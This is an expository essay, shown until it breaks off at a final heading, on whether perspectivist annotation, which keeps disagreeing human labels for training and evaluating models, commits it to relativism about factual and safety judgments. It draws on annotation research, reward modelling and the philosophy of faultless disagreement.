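# The relativism objection to perspectivist labels for factual and safety judgments

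## What are perspectivist labels?

Perspectivism in data annotation is the view that when people label the same item differently, their labels carry information worth collecting, and perhaps worth keeping while researchers train and test a model. It developed in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, as a reaction against reducing several people's judgments to one official answer. A perspectivist label is one person's answer treated as data in its own right, not just as a vote. Critics suspect this view of relativism, since some items seem to have a correct answer regardless of what anyone thinks.

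### How several labels become one

Most of the systems at issue learn from examples. Researchers gather items (comments, images, medical records, replies from an AI system), write instructions, and ask people, called annotators, to give each item a label from a fixed list, such as "offensive" or "not offensive". A learning algorithm then adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels, and the researchers test the model against labels on items that were not used in training. A wrong label in the training data can lead the model to give wrong answers, and a wrong label in the test data can lower the score of a model that gives the right one.

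Because annotators make mistakes and differ in their judgments, many projects ask several of them about each item and then combine the answers. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, call this combining step reduction. The most common method is a majority vote. Some projects give more weight to annotators who have proved reliable, and others have experts discuss an item until they agree. A family of statistical models, going back to Dawid and Skene in 1979, treats the true label as a hidden quantity and estimates it together with each annotator's error rate. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, point out that these models assume one hidden label per item, so they have to count any disagreement as unreliability in the annotators. Each of these methods produces a gold label, the single label that everyone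 who later uses the data treats as correct.

Using a single gold label is entirely sensible for some questions. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, gives the examples of whether an image contains a bird and what the capital of Italy is. She contrasts these with whether a comment is toxic, where a gold label may hide a real difference between people.

A soft label keeps that difference, or part of it. Suppose three of five annotators call a comment offensive and two do not. The gold label is "offensive". The soft label is the whole distribution, 0.6 for "offensive" and 0.4 for "not offensive". The usual way to train on it is to minimise the cross-entropy

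−Σ p(y) log q(y),

where p(y) is the share of annotators who gave label y and q(y) is the probability that the model assigns to it. With the gold label as target, p is 1 for "offensive", and the loss keeps falling as the model's probability for "offensive" approaches certainty. With the soft label the loss is lowest when the model's probability is exactly 0.6. The same quantity can serve at the test, as a measure of how closely a model's probabilities match the spread of human answers.

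A soft label still discards a lot of information. A reader cannot tell from the figures 0.6 and 0.4 whether the two dissenters share a background, had read the instructions, or would answer the same way next week. The last uncertainty is serious, since Xu and Jurgens cite work in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about a quarter of the time across four language tasks. Some methods keep more information by training a model to predict each annotator's answers separately, but they need enough labels from each person.

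### Preference data and reward models

Chatbots learn partly from a different sort of label. An annotator sees a prompt and two candidate replies and chooses the better one. The record of that choice (prompt, chosen reply, rejected reply) is one piece of preference data, and developers collect many thousands of them. They use them to train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and a reply and returns a single number, the score r. The standard recipe, which takes its name from the statisticians Bradley and Terry, ties scores to choices through the formula

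P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The developers then train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly.

The formula doesn't refer to correctness. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the chosen reply is often incorrect and only better than the alternative, which may also be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that an annotator may reward confidence in a reply whose answer is false. In mathematics, developers can avoid relying on annotators' preferences by automatically pairing a correct solution, as the chosen reply, with an incorrect one, as the rejected reply, but they can't do this for most of what people ask a chatbot.

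Annotators often disagree about preferences too. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual votes in two datasets of about ten and twelve thousand pairs of replies. They counted a pair as diverging when annotators disagreed on which reply was better, excluding pairs where all the votes were ties or slight preferences. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, and in HelpSteer2, 24% did. They then read a sample of the diverging pairs and noted the causes of disagreement, allowing several per pair. Reply length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Errors in the replies, which some annotators may have missed or thought minor, played a part in 14% and 24%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement reflects individual taste, and the figures support this, but such datasets use the same kind of label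 for matters of taste and matters of fact.

Here too, developers usually take a majority vote. If three annotators prefer reply A and two prefer reply B, the training data record only that A won, and the loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens. If the developers use all five votes, the best fit on that pair alone is a 0.6 probability that A is preferred, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.4. In practice, keeping all the votes does not guarantee that a model will learn the disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on every vote, the models still gave pairs with divided votes score gaps much like those on pairs where annotators agreed.

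### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually report how far annotators agree with a statistic named kappa. A raw percentage would flatter them, because two people who label at random will agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two annotators each give 100 comments one of two labels and agree on 80, so observed agreement is 0.8. If each had chosen by tossing a fair coin, they would have agreed on about half. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, gives this as one definition of chance. Under that definition, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which means the annotators achieved 60% of the agreement possible beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

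In Cohen's kappa, the best-known version, the chance term depends on how often each annotator uses each label. If both annotators call 90 of the 100 comments harmless, chance agreement becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the same observed agreement of 0.8 yields a kappa of about −0.11. The annotators agree on 80 harmless comments but never label the same comment offensive. Safety labels are typically skewed like this because the items that matter are rare.

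Zhang and colleagues report kappas of 0.268 and 0.389 for the two preference datasets, using a variant that penalises wide disagreements more than narrow ones. Both are low, but kappa measures only the amount of disagreement. It can be equally low whether the annotators have different tastes or half of them have misread the question.

### Weak and strong perspectivism

Researchers have doubted the single gold label since at least 2015, when Aroyo and Welty questioned the idea that each item in crowdsourced data has one truth. Basile and colleagues set out perspectivism as a framework in 2021. Shared tasks, in which research teams test their methods on the same set of labels, not reduced to one per item, ran in 2021, 2023 and 2025. The survey by Xu and Jurgens covers more than 110 works.

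Basile, Cabitza, Campagner and Fell describe a weak and a strong form of perspectivism. In the weak form, researchers collect as many labels for each item as they can, from as many annotators as they can, but may still reduce them to a single label by vote or discussion. Even a meeting of experts qualifies, provided that everybody present can state a view before the group settles on one. In the strong form, researchers keep all the labels and use them to train or benchmark the model. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) distinguishes the two forms by what the model predicts. Under the weak form it predicts one aggregated label, and under the strong form it predicts a distribution over labels or a separate answer for each group of people.

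A weak perspectivist can hold that every item has one correct label and want many annotators only because they are the best way to find it. Strong perspectivism keeps conflicting labels, so it attracts the relativism objection. Even the founding paper blurs the distinction a little. Its text recommends copying an item into the training set once for each label it received, as the easiest way to be a strong perspectivist, but its table of methods lists the same technique as weak.

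Basile and colleagues give several reasons for going that far. Some phenomena do not fit a single category. A majority vote adopts the opinion of whichever group supplied most of the annotators, and users can take disagreement as a warning that a case is borderline. They concede that several annotators are more expensive than one, especially when they are doctors, and that a model is harder to evaluate without a single answer to compare it with. They recommend the proposal for tasks "commonly understood as objective" as well as for matters of taste, and their leading example is medical decision making.

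### Variation and error

Two annotators can label the same item differently because both labels are defensible or because one annotator has made a mistake. Plank introduced the term "human label variation" for the first case. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because the latter implies that the views cannot all hold. In one of her examples, someone who is asked whether everything is OK replies that they are just mad at their agent. An annotator could defend interpreting this reply as either yes or no, and neither interpretation need be a matter of taste or a mistake.

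The second case is annotation error, which Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) define in *VariErr NLI* as a label that someone assigns for an invalid reason, such as misunderstanding the instructions or clicking the wrong button. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) adds misinformation to the causes. This matters here because an annotator can read the item carefully, follow the instructions and still make an error by sincerely reporting a false belief.

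Weber-Genzel and colleagues give an example that seems to contain both kinds of difference. Four annotators had to say whether one sentence makes another true, makes it false, or does neither. According to the first sentence, the price of a newspaper insert might be as low as 5 or 6 cents; according to the second, inserts can cost as much as $5. Two annotators answered "neither", since a lowest price doesn't determine the highest. A third answered "true", apparently having read cents as dollars, and rejected that label when reviewing it some weeks later. The fourth answered "false" because the text is about cents, not $5. This annotator also withdrew the label on review, yet two of the others thought the reasoning made sense. The third annotator's label is plainly an error, but the fourth's is harder to classify, even with a written explanation. Most datasets contain no explanations.

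Basile and colleagues note that the majority of annotators can also be wrong on complex items, where the real experts may be outnumbered. A majority vote then turns the mistake into the gold label, while a soft label preserves at least a trace of the right answer. They list separating error from variation on a large scale as an open research problem.

### Four items

Suppose now that five annotators label four items, and that they split three to two on every one.

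The first item is a joke about a religious group, and the annotators must say whether it is offensive. The second is the statement that antibiotics cure the common cold. It is false, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act against bacteria, but many people believe it, including two of the five annotators. In the third, a patient describes a new symptom to a chatbot, which replies that the symptom can wait a few days. The annotators must say whether the reply is medically safe. In the fourth, a user asks about the chemistry of a poison, possibly for an exam, and the chatbot answers in some detail. The annotators must say whether the answer gives dangerous assistance, meaning help that could enable serious injury to other people.

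All four soft labels are split 0.6 to 0.4, so a model trained on them learns to assign a probability of 0.6 to the majority answer each time. For the joke, that may accurately describe how people take it, but for the antibiotics, it teaches the model to assign a probability of 0.4 to something false. The last two items are harder to classify because each involves both facts about what would happen to somebody and a judgment about how much risk is acceptable. Should researchers keep the conflicting labels on all four?

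## What does the relativism objection say, and does any perspectivist hold the view it attacks?

Critics who raise the relativism objection answer no, and the antibiotics are their best case, since two mistaken annotators make no difference to what cures a cold. As an argument, the objection runs like this:

1. Some items have a correct label, and what makes it correct does not depend on what any annotator thinks.
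2. When annotators give such an item conflicting labels, at most one of the labels is correct.
3. Strong perspectivists keep all the labels and use them to train or test a model.
4. To use a label in this way is to treat it as correct.
5. So on these items strong perspectivists treat at least one incorrect label as correct.
6. They could justify this only by holding that each label is correct for the annotator who gave it.
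7. That is relativism, and premise 1 rules it out for these items.
8. Researchers should therefore find the correct label for these items and train on that alone.

Hardly anyone would dispute the first two steps for the antibiotics example, but steps 4 and 6 are less secure. The 0.4 in the soft label is the correct proportion of annotators who believe antibiotics cure colds, and a model built to predict annotators' answers would be right to reproduce it. The figure is false when read as the probability that antibiotics cure colds, which is how a chatbot user would probably take it. In step 6, the critic attributes a philosophical doctrine to people who mostly write about datasets, so that step needs checking against their writing. To extend the argument to the medical reply or the poison answer, a critic needs a further premise, that safety judgments are also items of this kind.

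### Sincerity and truth

Valette (2024) makes the most direct version of the charge in *What Does Perspectivism Mean?*, a paper for a workshop on perspectivist research, which accuses perspectivists of mistaking sincerity for truth. A label is sincere if it reports what the annotator really thinks, and true if the item is as the label describes it. Sincerity is therefore a fact about the annotator's psychology, not about the text. The two annotators who believe in antibiotics, for example, are sincere.

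In Valette's view, perspectivists now annotate the annotators rather than the texts. Valette argues that if a dataset records what annotators sincerely felt, anyone interpreting it needs to know what state they were in, such as whether they were tired, hungry or worried, and how long they had been working. Perspectivists recommend recruiting annotators from a range of cultures and levels of expertise, but a psychologist might think their mood just as relevant.

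Valette also makes a wider charge, likening perspectivism to the postmodern idea that there are many truths, all of them equal. He cites writers who blame that idea for post-truth politics and pseudoscience. In the next paragraph, though, he concedes that perspectivists do not claim to offer alternative scientific truths, only several interpretations that reflect annotators' opinions, which removes most of the charge. He would like researchers to build their collections of texts more carefully and rely more on computer-aided analysis, not return to the gold label. Much of his paper concerns the working conditions of annotators, whom he compares to workers on a production line. These conditions give him another reason to distrust disagreement, since some of it may come from tedious and badly paid work.

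How much Valette's distinction matters depends on what researchers ask annotators. If they ask annotators whether a joke offends them, a sincere answer is true, barring self-deception, but a sincere answer about whether antibiotics cure colds can be false. In an intermediate case that Valette mentions, annotators marking parts of speech in a low-resource language may disagree because they perceive its norms differently, which is not the same as differing in personal feeling. His distinction is a good argument against treating all labels alike, but it has no force where researchers want to measure the annotator's reaction.

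### A fixed floor

In the workshop paper *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) criticise pluralistic alignment, the programme of training AI systems to reflect the variety of human values instead of a single average. They focus on what developers should build and mention disagreement between annotators only in passing. But their proposal, a fixed floor with four parts, amounts to a rule about which disagreements a developer may respect.

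| Part of the floor | What it answers to | Proposed check |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Outcomes | Results on a measure chosen in advance |
| Factual accuracy | Reality | Calibration benchmarks and forecasting scores |
| Honesty | The model's own probabilities | Whether its stated confidence still matches them when testers reframe a prompt |
| Lawfulness | Whether rules apply predictably and to everyone alike | Institutional benchmarks of how predictable the rules are |

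A model should pursue competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, as far as it can. The other three parts are constraints, which it may not breach to give a more useful answer. If no answer satisfies all three, it should refuse. Each part can be settled by some means other than asking more annotators.

Kazeev and Phan allow a lot of pluralism above the floor. A model can adapt to local conventions such as date formats and respect different views on individualism and collectivism, or on economic growth and conservation. They allow pluralism on a disagreement if no external benchmark makes one side straightforwardly correct and a model could adopt either side without breaching the floor.

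Their case for the accuracy constraint is that people say they want an accurate AI, but when they judge a particular reply they favour what feels right given their existing beliefs. Those beliefs are often wrong in the same direction. For example, surveys find that the typical respondent in a rich country underestimates the share of the world's children who have been vaccinated. Annotators who lack expertise also tend to judge replies by their fluency, confidence and length. Hiring more annotators from the same population would therefore reproduce the same mistakes.

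This argument is strong, but it applies to majority votes at least as much as to perspectivism. When the majority is wrong, a soft label still keeps some trace of the right answer, which a gold label loses entirely. Kazeev and Phan's real objection is to using anyone's approval, however it is counted, as the standard for facts.

They also consider the objection that users may abandon a model that corrects them, and reply that AI companies already treat flattery as a defect. Another objection is that majorities have a democratic legitimacy that a fixed floor lacks. They answer that a legitimate procedure can still endorse a bad norm, and that "aggregate preference" in practice means the preferences of whichever annotators the budget covered.

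A relativist would instead object that the floor is itself a cultural product, a set of post-Enlightenment Western values that its defenders present as neutral. Kazeev and Phan grant that any defence of the floor comes from within a tradition, but they reply that the standard's structure matters, not its origin. Accuracy depends on reality, whereas the only way to find out which gender roles a population approves of is to ask its members.

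The reply succeeds for accuracy. Germ theory's European history has no bearing on whether antibiotics act against viruses. The reply is weaker for the rest of the floor, because an external check shows only that a question has an answer, not that developers ought to build that answer into a model. Developers can measure exactly how long users stay in a conversation, but Kazeev and Phan reject that as a goal. Somebody can also measure how uniformly a state applies its laws, but a person who puts loyalty to relatives above impersonal rules has not measured anything wrongly. For competence, somebody has to decide which outcome counts. Kazeev and Phan admit that educational advice could aim at earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion, and they leave the choice to the user.

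Their second argument does not depend on external checks. Accurate beliefs, honest informants and predictable rules help with almost any goal, so people who want very different things all have a reason to accept the floor. Kazeev and Phan call this "an objectivity of means, not of ends". They concede that it is not guaranteed for honesty and lawfulness, since an ideally informed humanity might still welcome some benevolent lies. They would forbid those lies anyway, so there the floor is a commitment they recommend rather than one everyone's goals already imply.

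The floor also helps little with judgments of harm. It settles the antibiotics example, and it might settle the medical reply by appeal to clinical outcomes. But an answer about the chemistry of a poison could be competent, accurate, honest and lawful and still be harmful. Kazeev and Phan note that safety limits on lawful but harmful replies remain in force, but they offer no external benchmark for where to set those limits.

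### Three claims about labels

Perspectivists could be making any of three claims when they defend the labels that a majority vote would discard:

- The evidence claim: labels are evidence about the annotators who gave them.
- The plurality claim: some items have several correct labels.
- The relativist claim: every label is correct for its holder.

*Position* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) gives an example that shows how much these differ. One hundred annotators read that technological advances generally come in waves, and had to say whether it follows that advances in electronics come in waves. Eighty-two answered that it follows, 17 that it neither follows nor conflicts, and one that the two sentences contradict each other.

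Someone certain that "follows" is the only right answer can still accept the evidence claim, because the figures show how people read the sentences. On the plurality claim, the 82 and the 17 may both be right, since annotators can reasonably understand the link between electronics and technological advances in different ways, but the annotator who saw a contradiction may still be wrong. Only the relativist claim makes that annotator right too, from his or her own standpoint, and it implies that no sincere label could ever be a mistake.

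An author who allows that a careful, sincere annotator can be wrong does not hold the relativist claim. This test is workable for writings about data, although philosophers have defended subtler forms of relativism, mostly for matters of taste.

### What perspectivists write about truth and error

Aroyo and Welty's wording comes nearest to relativism. Their 2015 paper is titled "Truth Is a Lie", and Valette quotes them on the "antiquated ideal of truth" and their own "new theory of truth". Their claim is narrower than these phrases suggest. In the longest passage Valette quotes, the theory "rejects the fallacy of a single truth for semantic interpretation" and aims to represent "the range of reasonable interpretations". This is a claim about what sentences mean, and it implies that some interpretations are not reasonable. Basile and colleagues quote them as rejecting the idea that there is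 always "one correct interpretation for every input example". One can reject that and still think most inputs have exactly one. Aroyo and Welty are therefore making the plurality claim in relativist language. Valette partly acknowledges this when he points out that only one of the seven "myths" they attack concerns truth, while the other six concern method.

The Perspectivist Data Manifesto, a joint statement by researchers in the field, makes the more modest evidence claim. Its signatories object that combining labels destroys "personal opinion, nuance, and rich linguistic knowledge", and ask researchers to release every annotator's labels. The datasets that Valette lists from the Manifesto concern hate speech, pejorative language and well-being at work, where annotators' reactions are a large part of what researchers want to know.

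The founding paper of 2021 is harder to classify. Basile and colleagues write that "full objectivity is a mirage", because circumstances affect every judgment or measurement, even a machine's. They also reject total subjectivity, because annotators share a language and a culture. They place every task between these extremes, on what they call the intersubjectivity spectrum, and link its position to how much annotators agree. The remark about the mirage concerns judgments, not the things people judge, so it is less alarming than it sounds. The air has a temperature even when a thermometer in direct sun misreads it.

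The spectrum is the bigger problem, because low agreement can also mean that a question is difficult. Basile and colleagues place medical diagnosis towards the subjective end partly because it demands experience and competence, which is a sign of difficulty. A researcher who kept every label because agreement was low would keep the most conflicting labels on the questions that annotators most often get wrong.

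Basile and colleagues do not advise this. They warn that keeping several labels can make the data less reliable, and for tasks with low agreement they suggest giving more weight to the most reliable annotators, which makes sense only if some labels are better than others. Elsewhere they waver. They hope that models will learn typical human errors "if it is plausible to define 'errors' on the basis of minority stances", and they complain that majority voting repeats the majority's "truth". Their shorter version, published in 2023, leaves out the passage about the mirage but keeps both of these phrases. It also keeps the open problem of how to separate subjectivity from error, and when that is possible at all. A relativist would not have this problem, because there would be no errors to separate. But Basile and colleagues extend their approach to medicine without having solved it.

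Xu and colleagues make the boldest claim for disagreement of all these writers. They argue that researchers first treated label variation as noise, then as a signal that could improve a model, and should now treat it as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*). This does not seem to make them relativists, because they want to preserve only legitimate disagreement, which they define to exclude annotation errors. For cases that need a single decision, they point to the courts, where divided judges issue one binding ruling and record the dissent. A dissenting judge usually thinks that the majority got the law wrong, so the comparison gives relativism little support.

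Xu and colleagues' definition is hard to apply. Their examples of error, such as carelessness and misunderstood instructions, do not include a sincere false belief, which is the problem in the antibiotics case. They also count it as legitimate variation when annotators give different weight to factual accuracy, concision, empathy and tone. Two annotators may both notice a wrong date in a reply and disagree about how much it matters, but their recorded choices would look the same if one of them had missed it. Xu and colleagues concede that variation remains difficult to tell from error, and that annotators' written reasons help but do not settle the matter.

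Kazeev and Phan would reject weighing accuracy against empathy, since they treat accuracy as a constraint that no amount of empathy can offset. The two sides disagree substantially about how much a wrong date matters, but neither thinks the date is correct for the annotator who missed the error.

### Can a constructed label be true?

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, come closer to denying that there is a truth for labels to match. "Ground truth" usually means the reference labels that researchers treat as correct, and in their subtitle they call every ground truth "a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth". People decide what to observe, with which instruments, under which categories, and who will assign the labels. Other decisions would have produced other reference labels. In one example, investigators trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of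 terrain, and it reached 74% accuracy. When they regrouped the same pixels into five broader types, a new model reached 92%. Högberg and colleagues argue that nobody can call either set of labels right without knowing its purpose.

At one point they go further and prefer to speak of "constructing sense" from data, because "making sense" suggests that "a ground truth exists independently and the goal is to correctly identify it". Taken literally, this seems to mean that items have no correct labels until people construct them.

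Högberg and colleagues' own examples are hard to reconcile with that. A catalogue of Martian craters lists a crater as fresh only if there is one image of the place without it and a later image with it. Högberg and colleagues remark that some "genuinely fresh" craters were probably labelled "not fresh". A crater can be genuinely fresh despite its label only if the label does not determine its age. They also ask whether putting mushrooms of unknown edibility in the poisonous class introduced errors into a popular mushroom dataset.

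A label can be constructed and still be true. A city map is a construction, and another mapmaker would have chosen a different scale and left out different streets, but a map that puts the station on the wrong side of the river is still wrong. The two sets of Martian labels are like maps at different scales, and both can be accurate. People choose the categories, and the ground on Mars determines which category fits.

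The word "construction" means more when people's responses help determine whether a label is correct. A joke is offensive at least partly because of how people take it, so a dataset of offensive jokes is a human construction that describes something people also helped create. People's responses do not make a mushroom poisonous, however, since poisonous mushrooms harm even people who think they are edible.

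Högberg and colleagues' practical advice does not require the stronger reading anyway. They want researchers to document their choices, compare several sets of reference labels, and claim reliability only for the context in which they have established it. They cite, as one reason, an MRI model whose performance fell by 47% on new data because undocumented processing had made the original task artificially easy. The drop matters because the model was less accurate than its earlier results suggested, and this reason appeals to truth in the ordinary sense.

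### Disagreement as a way to the truth

A perspectivist can also defend disagreement without questioning truth. In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) argue that disagreement helps people acquire knowledge, in complex objective tasks as well as subjective ones. They warn against "perspectival homogenization", in which developers suppress relevant disagreement without good reason and may make their systems less accurate and less fair as a result. A dissenter may have evidence that the others lack, and even without new evidence, a competent person's disagreement can give the others a reason to check their work.

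Perspectivists cite, among other examples, models that mislabel posts in African American English as toxic. Calling this mislabelling assumes that the posts have a correct label, which annotators who know the dialect are more likely to give and which a majority vote may discard. If every label were correct for the person who gave it, the majority could learn from these annotators only that they disagree.

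This defence covers less than a strong perspectivist might want. Fazelpour and Fleisher value only relevant disagreement, and they say that belonging to a marginalised group does not by itself give a person relevant knowledge. They also recommend that participants exchange their justifications as well as their verdicts. In the medical example, the two annotators who call the reply unsafe may have recognised a warning sign that the other three overlooked, and a vote would discard that information. In the antibiotics example, an exchange of reasons would soon reveal that two annotators had confused viruses with bacteria. Researchers might want to keep those two labels as a record of a common misconception, but the search for truth would give them no reason to train a model to reproduce it.

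The argument therefore supports collecting many labels and asking for reasons more than it supports using every label as a training target. A strong perspectivist who wants to keep a disagreement in the training data after somebody has resolved it would have to argue that variation is valuable in itself. Xu and colleagues argue this, but not about errors.

### Where the objection lands

The charge of relativism applies to a few sentences but to no developed position. Aroyo and Welty's slogans and Högberg and colleagues' remark about constructing sense are relativist if read literally. The charge does not apply to Xu and colleagues or to Fazelpour and Fleisher, and it mostly does not apply to Basile and colleagues, who want to separate subjectivity from error despite their remark about a mirage. None of these writers argues that a false medical claim is true for the people who believe it.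 Perspectivists have reasons other than relativism for keeping labels, so step 6 of the argument is mistaken.

The critics still have a serious complaint if they drop step 6. A learning algorithm receives the same target, including the falsehoods, whether the researcher who kept the labels is a relativist or a pluralist who failed to remove the errors. Perspectivists who reject relativism can keep falsehoods out of the target only if they can tell a defensible label from a mistaken one. Four years after Basile and colleagues left that problem open, Xu and colleagues still described it as a practical challenge.

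## When can two conflicting labels both be correct?

Two conflicting labels would both be defensible in a faultless disagreement. *Faultless Disagreement* (Kölbel 2004) defines this as a case where one thinker believes a proposition p, another believes not-p, and neither has made a mistake. In Kölbel's example, Olivia thinks Matisse is a better painter than Picasso, and Felicity thinks the opposite. Both know the paintings well and have thought about them, and most people would say that neither has made a mistake. Kölbel doesn't claim that every dispute about taste is faultless. Someone who ranks two film stars by beauty but has forgotten what one of them looked like has made a mistake that a photograph could correct.

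A short proof seems to rule out faultless disagreement altogether:

1. A believes p, and B believes not-p.
2. If p, then B believes something untrue.
3. If not-p, then A believes something untrue.
4. It is a mistake to believe something untrue.
5. So either A or B has made a mistake.

No step in the proof depends on the subject of the dispute, so the proof applies to disagreements about Matisse as well as disagreements about antibiotics. Using a weaker logic, which does not assume that either p or not-p must hold, makes little difference, because it still follows that A and B are not both free of mistakes.

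Anyone who calls two conflicting labels correct therefore has to say which step of the proof fails for that item. The annotators may have judged different propositions, the proposition's truth may depend on who assesses it, or the item may be a borderline case with no definite answer. If none of these holds, one of the annotators is mistaken.

### Answers to different questions

On a contextualist account, both labels can be correct when the question leaves something unspecified and the annotators fill it in differently. A bar can be local to Anchorage but not to Savannah, so people in the two cities can give opposite answers to "Is it local?" without contradicting each other.

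In *Interrater Disagreement Resolution*, Oortwijn, Ossenkoppele and Betti (2021) find that conflicting labels can both be correct when annotators interpret the same words differently. A car and a bicycle are similar if "similar" means belonging to the same category, but not if it means that the two words name the same thing. In another dataset they discuss, annotators labeled the phrase "missiles explode" as "some", "most" and "all". Some annotators were probably thinking of missiles that actually go off and others of what missiles can do, so all of them may be right.

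Oortwijn and colleagues conclude that disagreement is usually a sign of a badly specified task, except where researchers set out to collect different viewpoints. They want complete agreement for a gold label, so they define the key concepts in advance, compare the labels, and revise the guidelines when a conflict exposes a gap. This is good advice for the missile example. But a stricter instruction only gets everyone to answer the same question, which may be a poor one. If annotators were told to call a joke offensive only when it contains a slur, they would agree closely but miss most offensive jokes.

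The contextualist account works best where context is missing. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* distinguishes such cases from those where the meaning is clear and people still differ, such as "I hate boomers", which some readers count as hate speech and others don't. A contextualist can say that each reader has a private standard in mind, but then it is hard to see what they disagree about. MacFarlane (2014), in *Assessment Sensitivity*, points out that people reply "No, you're mistaken" to "Licorice is tasty", but that the same reply to "I like licorice" would be bizarre. Kölbel adds the case of someone who believes on Monday that Matisse is the better painter, looks at more paintings, and no longer thinks so by Wednesday. This person will say that Monday's belief was false, although it was true on Monday that he or she preferred Matisse, so believing that Matisse is better can't be the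 same as believing that one prefers him.

These are serious objections to a theory of what "tasty" means, but a researcher can avoid them by asking each annotator only "Does this joke offend you?" The resulting labels don't show whether the joke is offensive, which may be what the researcher wanted to know.

### Truth relative to an assessor

MacFarlane's own view is relativist. "Licorice is tasty" has the same content whoever says it, but whether it is true depends on the tastes of the person assessing it. Suppose Yum likes licorice and says it is tasty, while Yuk hates it and says it is not. From Yum's standpoint, her claim is accurate and his is not, and from Yuk's standpoint the reverse holds. They really disagree, because no single standpoint makes both claims accurate. Yet each follows MacFarlane's proposed rule for assertion, which is to assert only what is true from one's own standpoint.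 If Yum later stops liking licorice, she should withdraw her claim.

Kölbel reaches a similar position by changing step 4 of the proof, so that a mistake is believing something that is untrue from one's own perspective. He limits the consequences to certain subjects. If one person correctly believes that there are 25 chairs in a room, nobody can correctly believe otherwise, and children learn this as part of learning to count, whereas in learning the word "delicious" they find out that other people may differ about whether chocolate ice cream is delicious.

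Relativism supports perspectivism less than one might expect, because the researcher is an assessor too. If she finds a joke offensive, then on MacFarlane's view the "offensive" labels are accurate from her perspective and the others are not. She can say that the dissenters followed the rules, but not that they are right. MacFarlane avoids the phrase "faultless disagreement" for this sort of reason, since "faultless" might mean justified, true, accurate, or within the rules. He also describes a related view, nonindexical contextualism, on which each person's own standard decides whether their claim is accurate, so both labels can be accurate. He does not class this view as relativism, though a critic of perspectivism probably would.

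*Disagreement, Relativism and Doxastic Revision* raises another difficulty, which is that disagreement sometimes obliges people to reconsider their views, but faultless disagreement never does. This seems right for disagreements about whether licorice tastes good. It would be a bad rule for judging the reply to the patient with a new symptom, because an annotator who learns that two colleagues think the reply is unsafe ought to look at it again.

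### Borderline cases

A vague word has clear cases on either side and a range between them where competent speakers hesitate. "Tall" is vague, and so are "offensive" and "safe". MacFarlane notes that the height needed to count as tall varies with context, although height itself is objective. Similarly, two annotators might agree on exactly how risky a medical reply is and differ only over whether that much risk still counts as safe.

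Some philosophers hold that the meaning of a vague word leaves borderline cases undecided, so a speaker may apply the word or not. Epistemicists hold that there is a sharp cut-off that nobody can locate, so one of the annotators is wrong. The choice between these theories makes little difference to a dataset, because under either one the researcher has no better label to replace the two conflicting ones. Oortwijn and colleagues recommend adding an "ambiguous" option, so that annotators need not choose arbitrarily, and asking those who use it to say what was unclear.

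Vagueness doesn't explain every split, though. The philosopher Crispin Wright groups borderline cases with unsolved problems in mathematics as quandaries, questions on which people don't know what to say or how to find out. Kölbel replies that disputes about taste are different, since people easily make up their minds about sardines. Likewise, if annotators on both sides label the joke immediately and confidently, they are probably not hesitating over a borderline case.

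### When one annotator is wrong

The remaining possibility is that the proof is sound for the item. As MacFarlane says, a colour-blind person who calls a green fruit red is wrong, and nobody would add that the fruit is red for that person.

People can be wrong without being at fault. *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement* (Hu, 2020) defends a new version of the epistemic account, on which at least some disagreements that look faultless involve a false belief, even though both parties followed the norms for forming beliefs. Two careful doctors who disagree because they have seen different parts of a patient's record might be an example. Kölbel finds a related view puzzling for matters of taste, because it implies that someone could have all the relevant evidence, reason correctly, and still be wrong about who is prettier. This puzzle does not arise in the antibiotics example, because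 the two mistaken annotators don't know a fact about biology.

### The four items again

Five annotators can differ for several reasons at once, so more than one account may fit the same item.

| Item | Contextualist account | Relativist account | Vagueness account | Error account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke about a religious group | Fits if some report their own reaction and others predict believers' reactions | Fits if offensiveness depends on the assessor's sensibility | Fits if the joke is only mildly rude | Fits if someone missed an allusion |
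| "Antibiotics cure the common cold" | Fits only on a strained reading of "cure" | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits |
| Reply that a symptom can wait | Fits if some have a typical patient in mind and others the worst case | Fits, at most, the question of how much risk is acceptable | Fits if the risk is near the limit | Fits if someone overlooked a warning sign |
| Answer about a poison | Fits if annotators differ on whether textbook facts count as assistance | Fits, at most, the question of how much risk is acceptable | Fits if the detail stops just short of being usable | Fits if someone misjudged what the answer enables |
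| **Keep both labels?** | Yes, with a record of the question each annotator answered, or ask a clearer question | Yes, with each label tied to its annotator's standard | Yes, or add a "borderline" label | No, except as a record of the mistake |

Only the relativist account makes truth relative to a standpoint, and none of the four items requires that account. Even a perspectivist who says that both labels on the joke are correct can explain this by an open question or a vague word. Step 6 of the relativism argument, that only relativism could justify keeping both labels, therefore fails for the plurality claim too.

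The contextualist defence requires a record of which question each annotator answered. A soft label doesn't include that record, so a model is trained on it as if the annotators had given conflicting answers to the same question.

### Does relativism refute itself?

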